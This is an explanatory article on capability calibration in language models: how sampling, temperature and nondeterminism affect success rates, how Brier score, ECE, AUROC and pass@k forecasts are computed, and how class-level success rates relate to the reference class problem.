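# Capability calibration in language models: estimating success rates instead of judging single answers

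## Confidence, calibration and how both are scored

Capability calibration is the agreement between the estimated chance that a language model will answer a question correctly and the share of its attempts that are correct. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) introduced the term. The underlying idea is much older and comes from weather forecasting, where a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. Calibration matters for language models because they will attempt almost anything, and their wrong answers often read as fluently as their right ones. Anyone who knew the chance of success beforehand could pass a hopeless task to a stronger model, pay for several attempts at a doubtful one, or hand it to a person.

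### Sampling and grading

A language model writes its text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At every step it computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token k) = exp(zₖ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …]

The software then samples, which means it draws one token at random with those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. T is the temperature, which sets how strongly the draw favours the top-scoring token. With three candidates scoring 2, 1 and 0, the top-scoring one gets 67 percent of the probability at T = 1, 87 percent at T = 0.5 and 51 percent at T = 2. At T = 0, the software skips the draw and takes the top-scoring token.

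Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one unlucky draw early in a calculation can make the rest of the solution wrong. The same model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, even if nothing has changed.

Setting the temperature to 0 only partly removes the variation between a model's answers to the same prompt. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 0 from Qwen3-235B, all to the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman", and got 80 different texts. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The texts differed because servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which slightly changes the rounding.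 When He made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Such differences matter little in a short biography, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, early rounding differences can grow until they affect accuracy.

Users of some commercial models cannot choose the temperature. According to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one model accepts only the default value of 1. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An answer is therefore usually a random draw, and a "chance of success" applies to one model under one set of settings.

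Scoring a confidence also requires judging whether the answer is correct. Most grading in this field is all or nothing. In *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), for example, a program called the verifier compares the answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. A verifier can compare final results for a mathematics problem and run tests on computer code. Free text is harder to grade because the same answer can be worded in different ways. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A grader that treats these as different answers will mark a correct answer wrong, and such errors affect every score described below.

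### What it means to be calibrated

Confidence is any estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance of success. The model may state it when asked, a small classifier may compute it from the model's internal activity, or a separate program may predict it from the model's past results. All three kinds of estimate are scored the same way.

The standard definition of calibration uses a weather forecaster. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, takes all the days on which the forecaster gave a 30 percent chance of rain and counts how often it rained. The forecaster is well calibrated if the long-run share is 30 percent and the observed frequency also matches every other forecast probability. On a chart of observed frequency against forecast probability, a well-calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Dawid notes that experienced weather forecasters do rather well by this standard.

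Dawid also warns against reading the 30 percent as an estimate of some true probability of rain on that day. We cannot repeat the day to see how often it rains, but we can ask a language model the same question a thousand times and measure its success rate.

### Three scores on ten predictions

Suppose a model answers ten questions, giving a confidence with each answer, and a grader marks the answers. The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

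| Question | Confidence | Answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.6 | right | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.6 | right | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.2 | wrong | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.2 | wrong | 0.04 |

The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The last column adds up to 1.96 over ten questions, so the score is 0.196. Question 4 alone contributes 0.81 of that total, because squaring penalizes a confident mistake heavily.

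**Expected calibration error**, or ECE, groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's confidence with its success rate. At 0.9 the model got three of four right, a gap of 0.15. At 0.6 it got two of four, a gap of 0.10, and at 0.2 it got neither of two, a gap of 0.20. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the predictions gives 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14. The model was overconfident in all three groups, since its confidence exceeded its success rate in each.

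Real confidences rarely take only three values, so someone has to choose the boundaries between groups. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, divided the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups with the same number of predictions in each. For the table above, ten intervals of equal width again give an ECE of 0.14, while ten groups of equal size would hold one prediction each and give 0.36. Larger samples reduce the difference, but an ECE is hard to interpret without knowing how the predictions were grouped.

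**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 16 pairs, the two tie in 7, and the failure has the higher confidence in 2. The AUROC is therefore (16 + 3.5) / 25 = 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

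### Calibration without discrimination

ECE measures calibration. AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures. Meteorologists have long kept the two apart, and the course outline of Wilson, in *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, gives them separate headings and separate tools. Changing the confidences on the same ten questions shows how far they can diverge:

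| Confidence given | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.196 |
| Corrected to the observed rates (0.75, 0.5 and 0) | 0 | 0.78 | 0.175 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 on every right answer, 0.9 on every wrong one | 0.45 | 1 | 0.405 |

The model got half the questions right, so a constant forecaster who writes 0.5 every time has an ECE of zero but cannot tell an easy question from a hard one. Dawid makes this point about someone who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain, and Finlay and colleagues repeat it as a warning about language models. The forecasts in the last row of the table have the opposite fault. They rank the questions perfectly, but anyone who took the 0.9 literally would be wrong every time.

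A miscalibrated forecaster with good discrimination is easier to repair than the constant forecaster. Recalibration uses past results to correct stated probabilities, for example by lowering 0.9 to 0.75, but it cannot help the constant forecaster distinguish hard questions from easy ones. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, systems in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed that model's finished work on 100 programming tasks. On average they estimated a 73 percent chance that the work was correct, but only 35 percent of it was. Fitting a smooth curve from stated to observed success cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC was a poor 0.58 before the correction, and a rising curve cannot change it because the tasks stay in the same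 order. A near-perfect ECE is therefore little evidence that the estimates can help anyone choose between tasks.

The Brier score responds to both qualities, which makes it a good single number, though not one to compare across different sets of questions. A constant forecaster who knows the average success rate b scores b(1 − b). That is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time but only 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten, so an easy set of questions flatters everybody. The useful comparison is with the constant forecaster on the same questions. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, did just this with ten actual rain forecasts. They scored 0.19, against 0.42 for a constant 30 percent, the share of occasions on which it had rained. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2. Halving the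 figures puts them on the modern scale.)

### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

Brier worried about forecasters who study the scoring system more closely than the weather, and who then forecast something other than what they believe. A scoring rule is proper if the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they actually hold. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let p be the true chance of success and s the stated one:

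expected score = p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²
= (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on s. The first is zero when s = p and positive otherwise, so reporting a value above or below p worsens the expected score.

Not every plausible scoring rule rewards stating the true chance of success. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and result, and a task has a true chance of 0.7. Stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, whereas claiming certainty lowers it to 0.30. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30. ECE doesn't prevent misreporting either, since a forecaster who knows that one task is easy and another hard can still reach zero by stating the average chance for both. This matters for training as well as testing, because a model rewarded under an improper rule would learn to misstate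 its chances.

### From rain to language models

Brier's score came out of the US Weather Bureau, and for decades calibration was studied mainly by meteorologists, statisticians and psychologists. Machine learning researchers took it up seriously when image classifiers became both accurate and overconfident. Guo and colleagues compared a small 1998 design with a 110-layer network from 2016. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the newer one was more accurate but highly overconfident. They suggested that a large network that has learned to classify nearly all its training images can still improve its training score by raising its confidence. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's scores by one fitted number, the same T as in the softmax above, and leaves its choice of label unchanged. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*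 (2021) revisited the question with newer image models. For language models, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found their probabilities badly calibrated. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues found much better calibration in models of up to 52 billion parameters, at least on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where calibration improved with model size. They also trained models to predict, before producing an answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. These predictions partly generalized to unfamiliar kinds of task, but were poorly calibrated there.

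### Before, during and after the work

How a confidence estimate can be used depends on when it is requested. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates before, during and after a coding task. The agent estimating beforehand could read the task and the existing code but could not change or run anything, to keep it from attempting the task. During the work, an agent judged the attempt so far at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the steps. Afterwards, a reviewer judged the finished change. In one example, the estimates for a repair to a login service rose from 72 percent to 78 and then 92, but the repair failed.

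An attempt in this experiment took up to about fifteen minutes of computing, and larger jobs can take far longer. Only an estimate made beforehand can avoid all of that computing, because a low number lets someone send the task elsewhere before the attempt starts. An estimate made halfway through can avoid at most the remaining half. One made at the end comes too late to shorten the attempt, though it can still stop a bad result from being used. That final review also cost about $0.23 per task in this experiment.

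Kaddour and colleagues did not find that estimates made after the work were better than those made before it, although the later ones draw on more evidence. The AUROC fell from 0.62 before the work to 0.58 after it for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that early estimates are better, only that later ones cannot be assumed to be. Estimates made during the work were little better. Claude's average confidence fell from 58 percent at the first checkpoint to 17 percent at the last, and it fell on tasks Claude went on to solve as well as on those it failed.

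Finlay and colleagues stress that estimates made before and after an attempt also measure different things. Before the attempt, there is no answer to judge, so the best possible confidence is the share of attempts that would succeed, which is 0.5 for a question the model gets right half the time. Once an answer exists, a perfect judge would give it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

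## Why one answer is weak evidence of what a model can do

A model's success rate on a question, p, is the share of attempts that would succeed. Yang and colleagues call this expected accuracy and define it as a limit. If you repeatedly sample the model on the question under fixed settings and grade every answer 1 or 0, the average grade approaches p. Changing the model, settings, prompt or grader can change p.

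Researchers estimate a model's success rate, p, from a finite number of answers, n, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If p is 0.7, the standard error is 0.46 with one answer, 0.14 with ten and 0.05 with a hundred. Yang and colleagues used a hundred answers per question, which still leaves a 95 percent margin of about nine points either way. One answer can only give an estimate of 0 or 1, and both are wrong unless the model always succeeds or always fails. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the small open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had success rates anywhere from 0 to 1, both on questions where one sampled answer was wrong and on questions where it was right.

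### Two targets for one confidence

Most earlier research on language models compared a model's confidence with whether a single answer was correct. Yang and colleagues call agreement between the two response calibration. Capability calibration instead compares confidence with p, the model's success rate.

If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time (p = 0.7), the ideal capability confidence is always 0.7, while the ideal response confidence is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A judge could assign a response confidence without knowing which model wrote the answer, but a capability confidence describes a particular model and has to change when the model does. For an image classifier that always gives the same picture the same label, p is either 0 or 1 and the two ideal confidences are the same, so earlier calibration researchers had no need to separate them.

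The Brier score works with either target. Let s be the confidence and C the grade of one answer. The response loss is (s − C)², averaged over the answers the model might give, and the capability loss is (s − p)². The identity that showed the Brier score to be proper connects them:

average of (s − C)² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the variance of correctness, which measures how much the grade varies from one attempt to the next. Averaging over all the questions gives the decomposition that Yang and colleagues prove:

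capability loss = expected response loss − average variance of correctness

For a question with p = 0.7, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and two forecasters score as follows:

| Confidence | Loss against p | Expected loss against single answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 is exactly right, yet its Brier score against single answers is 0.21 on average. No confidence computed from the question alone can average lower, because the question does not determine which answer the model will give.

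The identity assumes that s is the same for every answer to the question. A judge who reads the answer can bring the response loss below p(1 − p) by giving high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones. A perfect judge gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, so its response loss is 0. But if p is 0.7, its confidence differs from p by 0.3 on seven answers in ten and by 0.7 on the other three. This gives a capability loss of 0.21, which equals the response loss of a judge who always reports p.

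### Equal accuracy, unequal models

Benchmarks usually report accuracy, the average of p over their questions. Two models with the same accuracy can behave very differently when someone runs them more than once. Suppose a uniform model has p = 0.6 on each of ten questions, while a split model always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Both are 60 percent accurate.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. All k attempts on a question fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that all k answers are right is pᵏ. Both formulas assume independent attempts at a fixed p. Averaged over the questions, they give:

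| Success rates | Accuracy | At least one of five right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: 0.6 on every question | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| Split: 1 on six questions, 0 on four | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| U-shaped: many near 0 or 1, some between | 60% | 83% | 34% |

A programmer with a reliable set of tests would prefer the uniform model, since they can use the tests to find the one program in five that works. Someone who needs the same task done correctly every day would prefer the split model, at least for the six tasks it can do. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which one model has p = 0.1 on every question and another always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. The second model is five times as accurate, but with a reliable checker and enough attempts, the first would solve every question while the second would still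 solve only half.

Real models fall between the uniform and the split case. Wang grouped models of similar accuracy, pooled their answers to each question, and found that the success rates fit a beta distribution with parameters a and 1 − a, where a is the average accuracy. This distribution is U-shaped, with most questions near 0 or 1, and the last row of the table follows from it with a = 0.6. Stronger models tend to have more questions at the two ends, while very weak ones usually have a single peak. Because Wang pooled answers from several models, the curve describes a typical model at a given accuracy, and individual models may differ.

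The curve also shows how much a single answer should change our estimate of a question's success rate. Before any attempt, the best guess is the average, 0.6. One right answer raises it to 0.8, and one wrong answer lowers it to 0.3. Five right answers out of five raise it to 0.93. A single grade is therefore informative, but even after a failure we should expect the model to succeed on about 30% of further attempts.

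Accuracy can also stay about the same while individual results change. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) examined diffusion language models, which produce text by refining many positions at once. Changing the type of graphics chip or the numerical precision hardly changed their accuracy. On coding tasks, however, whether an answer was correct changed in 3 to 10 percent of cases.

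### Forecasting repeated attempts

Forecasting pass@k for a set of questions requires the success rate p for each question, not just the average. Putting the average of 0.6 into the formula gives 99 percent at k = 5 for all three rows of the table above, but that is right only for the uniform model.

Suppose a model gives three right answers out of ten. Using 0.3 as p gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. This method underestimates pass@5 on average, because the estimate of p is noisy and the formula is curved. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) sets out the usual remedy, which is to count subsets. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten answers, and 21 of them contain only wrong ones. The estimate is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 92 percent.

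Yang and colleagues used pass@k to compare response-level confidence with capability confidence. They used the 500 competition-style problems in MATH-500 and 90 problems from the AIME, a harder American mathematics exam. They converted each confidence s into a forecast of pass@k, 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, and averaged the squared difference between the forecast and the measured pass@k across problems. They tried three sources of confidence. The first was a perfect response-level score, which is the grade of one sampled answer, 0 or 1. The second was a perfect capability score, which is the measured success rate. The third was a probe, a small classifier they trained to predict the success rate from the model's internal activations when it reads the question.

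| Model and problems | One graded answer, k = 1 | One graded answer, k = 64 | Probe, k = 1 | Probe, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 0.035 | 0.080 | 0.037 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.054 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, AIME | 0.097 | 0.340 | 0.109 | 0.158 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 0.052 | 0.417 | 0.058 | 0.299 |
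| gpt-oss-20b, AIME | 0.107 | 0.222 | 0.097 | 0.058 |

Forecasts from the measured success rate had errors of at most 0.004. These errors are small almost by construction, because the forecast and the result it predicts both depend on the model's sampled success rate, so they show little beyond correct arithmetic. The single grade's errors are more informative. A grade of 0 forecasts failure however many attempts the model gets, so the forecast gets worse as the number of attempts, k, grows and the model solves problems it missed at first.

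The probe never saw an answer, yet it beat the perfect response-level score in 11 of the 12 comparisons at k = 1, 4, 16 and 64 on MATH-500. On the AIME it did so in only 7 of 12. Its error there for Qwen3-8B was 0.299, while forecasting 50 percent for every problem could not give an error above 0.25. Hard problems are difficult to forecast at large k because small errors in the estimated success rate p grow. Confusing a success rate of 0.001 with one of 0.02 is a negligible error at k = 1, but the first gives a pass@64 of 6 percent and the second gives 73 percent.

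The k = 1 column for the single grade also directly measures the variance of correctness, because the squared difference between one grade and p averages p(1 − p). Dividing this by the total variance in grades, calculated from each model's accuracy, gives the share of variation that comes from which answer was sampled rather than from differences between questions. That share runs from about 32 percent for Qwen3-8B on the AIME to 59 percent for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500. Wang's beta curve predicts 50 percent.

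### Whether the choice of target changes any decision

Despite these results, testing confidence against single answers need not lead a developer to choose the wrong method. A single graded answer is a noisy but unbiased label for p. When confidences are computed from the question alone, the decomposition implies that response loss and capability loss rank methods identically in expectation. The two losses differ by the variance of correctness, which depends only on the model and the question, so the difference is the same for every method.

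Yang and colleagues measured how often the noise from grading one answer per question changes which method of estimating confidence looks best. They compared three methods in 21 settings (three models on seven datasets): asking the model for a probability, reading the probability it assigns to "Yes" when asked whether it can answer, and using a probe. They then simulated 100,000 tests with one graded answer per question and checked whether the method with the lowest loss was the same one chosen using a hundred answers per question. The choice could differ in 6 of the 21 settings. For gpt-oss-20b, it differed in 12.3 percent of trials on MATH-500, 6.0 percent on the AIME, and fewer than 5 percent on each of the other datasets.

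Choosing the wrong method on MATH-500 did little harm, because the two leading methods had capability losses of 0.019 and 0.022 and forecast pass@k almost equally well. On the AIME the losses were further apart, at 0.058 and 0.097, but with only 90 problems an unlucky set of answers could still reverse the order. Choosing the wrong method there made the forecasts worse for 1, 4 and 16 attempts, but not for 64.

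With enough questions, even one attempt at each can reveal large errors in a model's estimates. Khaitan and Ortega (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select open problems in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50 percent chance of settling. After an audit, 87 problems remained. The model's average estimate was 61.7 percent, but it resolved only nine problems (10.3 percent). Luck might shift that share by a few points, but it cannot explain a gap of 51 points. The 87 outcomes still cannot establish whether the estimate for any particular problem was too high.

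Measuring how good a method is in absolute terms requires repeated answers to each question. A response loss of 0.21 could come from a method that predicts perfectly on questions with p = 0.7, or from a poor one that predicts 0.54 on questions the model always solves. More answers distinguish the two cases. With n answers per question, the measured loss exceeds the true capability loss by p(1 − p)/n on average, and n = 1 gives the ordinary response loss. Yang and colleagues estimate this excess as p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), where p̂ is the observed share of right answers, and subtract it. The correction is undefined for n = 1, because one grade contains no information about how much grades vary. With two or more answers it works, but noisily.

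### What happens at temperature zero

At temperature 0 the model should always produce the same answer, so its probability p of answering correctly should be 0 or 1. The variance of correctness is then zero, and the two kinds of calibration are the same. But using temperature 0 to avoid the problem changes the quantity being measured.

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured how success rates changed with temperature for four models on coding, mathematics and social reasoning, typically with 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate either started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose, or started at 0, climbed to a peak and then fell. Many questions in the second group were easy. The model's top-scoring answer was wrong, but a little randomness was enough to lead it to a correct one. A test at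 temperature 0 would record such a question as a complete failure, although a user with ordinary settings would usually get a right answer.

Evaluations sometimes mix sampling temperatures. In *Walking Through Uncertainty*, a study of models that take sound as input, Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026) graded one answer at temperature 0.1 and estimated uncertainty from ten answers at temperature 1.0, which they describe as common practice. This is reasonable for judging the low-temperature answer, but that answer's grade does not measure p at temperature 1.0.

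Even at temperature 0, the output is not fully fixed in practice, because rounding differences can tip the choice between two nearly tied tokens, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at temperature 0, gpt-4o-mini gave a different output about a quarter of the time and llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time. These figures overstate the variation in correctness, since different outputs often contain the same answer. Still, p at temperature 0 is best measured rather than assumed, and the provider's servers should be counted among the settings it depends on.

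### How stable p is across temperatures

An estimate of p would be of little use if a small change in settings made it inaccurate. Yang and colleagues measured success rates at each model's recommended temperature, half that temperature and a quarter of it, using TriviaQA, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and general examination questions (MMLU). Average accuracy changed by at most about 1.2 percentage points. The ranking of questions by difficulty also changed little on TriviaQA and MMLU, with rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.98. The correlations fell as low as 0.64 on GSM8K, where the models solved most problems nearly every time, which left few real differences to rank.

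Success rates on individual questions changed more than the averages did. The largest change was for gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA between temperatures 1.0 and 0.25, where the mean squared change in p was 0.021, or about 14 percentage points for a typical question. Sampling error in two sets of a hundred answers can account for at most 0.005 of the 0.021. The experiment tested only reductions in temperature and left out the hardest problems.

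Wu and colleagues found that temperature matters on hard problems. Average accuracy for Qwen3-4B was nearly identical across temperatures, but the model solved some difficult AIME problems at one temperature and never at another. In one example, it succeeded in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. That example is weak evidence by itself, since a model with the same tiny success rate at both temperatures would fail all 1,024 attempts about one time in seven. A larger comparison is more persuasive. Raising the number of attempts at a single temperature from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no more problems, after GPT-5 was used to filter out correct answers without valid reasoning. Spreading attempts over many temperatures solved two more of the thirty problems.

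Orly and colleagues later found only a modest practical gain from mixing temperatures. The best mixture beat any fixed temperature by about 10 percent for some numbers of attempts, and most of that advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature to suit the number of attempts. A success rate measured at a nearby temperature is usually good enough for someone planning one attempt. It is less safe to rely on for a thousand attempts, because the difference between p = 0 and p = 0.002 barely changes a Brier score but raises pass@1,000 from zero to 86 percent.

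### Rewording and multiple right answers

People who ask whether a model can answer a question seldom have one wording in mind, but p is defined for one exact prompt. In the drift experiment with gpt-4o-mini and llama3.1-8b, outputs varied markedly more when the researchers altered the input. Suppose a model has p = 0.9 on one wording and 0.5 on another. If users choose between the two equally often, their overall success rate is 0.7, and a test that used only the first wording would overestimate it. Wang treats prompt formatting as one more source of variation that an evaluator can sample and average over. The average describes the question as people actually ask it, but the evaluator must decide which wordings count as the same question.

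Questions with several correct answers cause a different problem for a popular way of estimating p, which is to sample several answers and use their agreement as the confidence. Any correct answer earns a 1 under the definition of p, but correct answers can differ from each other. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to name one person who received the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics. A model that alternates between Martin Perl and Frederick Reines is right every time, but its answers agree only half the time.

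One benchmark contains 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-70B increased from 48.0 to 61.7 percent, while agreement among its answers fell from 51.3 to 35.9 percent. Agreement was therefore a close estimate of accuracy on single-answer questions, only three points too high, but was 26 points too low on questions with six answers. The effect was stronger in the 70B model than in the 8B version, perhaps because a model that can produce more of the correct answers alternates between more of them.

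### When to judge the answer instead

Response calibration is the right standard for deciding whether to use a particular answer. If a model's success rate p on a question is 0.7, three answers in ten are wrong, but a capability confidence gives all ten the same 0.7. Only a judgement that takes the answer into account, for instance by finding an arithmetic slip, can tell the wrong answers from the right ones. The same holds for choosing the best of several answers to one question, since they all share the same p.

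The distinction also matters in training. Finlay and colleagues trained models to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The target for the early confidence was the share of right answers among several attempts at the question, and the target for the late one was the grade of the answer just given. They also trained versions with the targets swapped, then scored the late confidence against individual answers. On mathematics problems like those in training, swapping the targets raised the expected calibration error of a 30-billion-parameter model from 0.022 to 0.087 but slightly lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter model. On three sets of questions unlike those in training, swapping raised the error for both models. On TriviaQA, for example, the larger model's error rose from 0.111 to 0.256.

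Even with the matched targets, the models made limited use of their answers. On the unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's confidence changed little between the early and late estimates, rising by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and falling by 3.6 when it was wrong. A perfect judge that started at 70% confidence would rise by 30 points when the answer was right and fall by 70 when it was wrong.

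## From a single question to a class of tasks

A success rate p applies to one question, but most questions a model receives in use are new, so forecasting its results on them requires a rate for a whole class of questions. The class success rate is the average of p over the questions in a defined class, weighted by how often each occurs. If a company's model has a class success rate of 0.9 on billing queries, 0.9 is a reasonable forecast for the next billing query, even though the model hasn't been tested on it.

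The average doesn't show how success rates differ between questions, so the uniform and split models described earlier both have a class rate of 0.6. A class rate can also stay almost the same when the model changes. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, briefly trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on medical questions and retested it on four unrelated tasks. Accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points, because 3.56 percent of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61 percent from wrong to right.

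The Brier score measures this loss of detail. Someone who knows only a question's class does best by stating the class rate every time, and their capability loss is then the variance of p within the class. If half the questions have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.3, the class rate is 0.6 and the loss is 0.09. Splitting the class into its easy and hard halves would reduce the loss to zero. With unlimited data, narrower classes never make the forecast worse, down to a class of one question, whose rate is p. In practice, data are limited, and there are many ways to narrow a class.

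### One question, many classes

Suppose a customer writes in German to ask whether the late fee on her bill is lawful. Her query belongs to the classes of legal, billing, German and short queries, and the model may have a different success rate on each. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among such classes the reference class problem. John Venn observed in 1866 that any single thing belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

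Reichenbach's advice often fails to pick out one class. The model might get 60 percent of legal queries right and 85 percent of German ones, when nobody has graded a German legal query. Neither class contains the other, and the two percentages don't determine the success rate on German legal queries, which might be lower or higher than both.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that versions of the reference class problem affect the other main interpretations of probability as well as the one that defines it as a frequency. His remedy is to treat every probability as relative to a condition. "The chance of success given that the query is legal" and "the chance of success given that it is in German" are different quantities that can both be correct, so no class is uniquely right. Hájek concedes that the remedy does not settle which of the two to act on.

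With a language model, an evaluator can sometimes avoid choosing a class by sampling repeated answers to the German query and measuring p directly. The evaluator still needs a class when the estimate is due before the first attempt, when nobody can grade the answers, or when each attempt takes hours. These conditions are common, so the problem is smaller for language models but still exists.

In practice, the class depends on the decision being made. A company deciding whether to let the model handle its legal queue needs the success rate on the legal queries it expects to receive. If it can decide query by query, it should use whatever it can tell about each query beforehand, including the language. The choice of class also matters less often than one might expect from the philosophical puzzle. A company that accepts any answer with at least a 50 percent chance of being right would accept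 the answer to the German query whether the estimate was 60 or 85 percent. The two classes lead to different actions only if the cutoff is between those figures, and a company with such a cutoff has a good reason to grade the model's answers to some German legal queries.

I find that reply convincing for choosing which queries to count, but less convincing for choosing how to divide them. Topic, language and length are all visible before the model answers, and the decision doesn't determine which of them predicts success.

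### When the mix of tasks changes

Suppose the company's model is right on 90 percent of billing queries and 60 percent of legal ones. If billing queries outnumber legal ones two to one, its overall success rate is (2 × 0.9 + 0.6) / 3, or 80 percent. If the ratio reverses, the rate falls to 70 percent, although the model is no worse at either kind of query.

The mix can also determine which of two models has the higher overall rate. A rival model that gets 80 percent of billing queries and 75 percent of legal ones right has an overall rate of 78 percent under the first mix, slightly below the company's model. Under the reversed mix it has 77 percent and leads by almost seven points. A company can work out the overall rate for its own mix if it knows the rates for both kinds of query, but not from the benchmark average alone. The separate rates hold only while the makeup of each group stays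 the same. If the legal queries shift from tenancy to tax, the company's model may no longer get 60 percent of them right, so the company has to watch for such changes while the model is in use.

A model can also have a high overall score and still not be good enough at a particular kind of work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the capabilities index that Epoch AI, a research group, builds from many benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

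### Calibration within groups

Confidences can hide the same differences. Suppose billing queries outnumber legal ones two to one, and a forecaster gives every query a confidence of 0.8. If it is 20 points overconfident on legal queries and 10 points underconfident on billing queries, the errors cancel and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. They cancel only at that mix. If legal queries instead outnumber billing ones two to one, the ECE rises to 0.10.

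A forecaster that is calibrated within each group doesn't have this weakness. If 70 percent of the billing queries given a confidence of 0.7 succeed, and the same is true of the legal queries, then 70 percent of the queries given 0.7 will succeed in any mix of the two.

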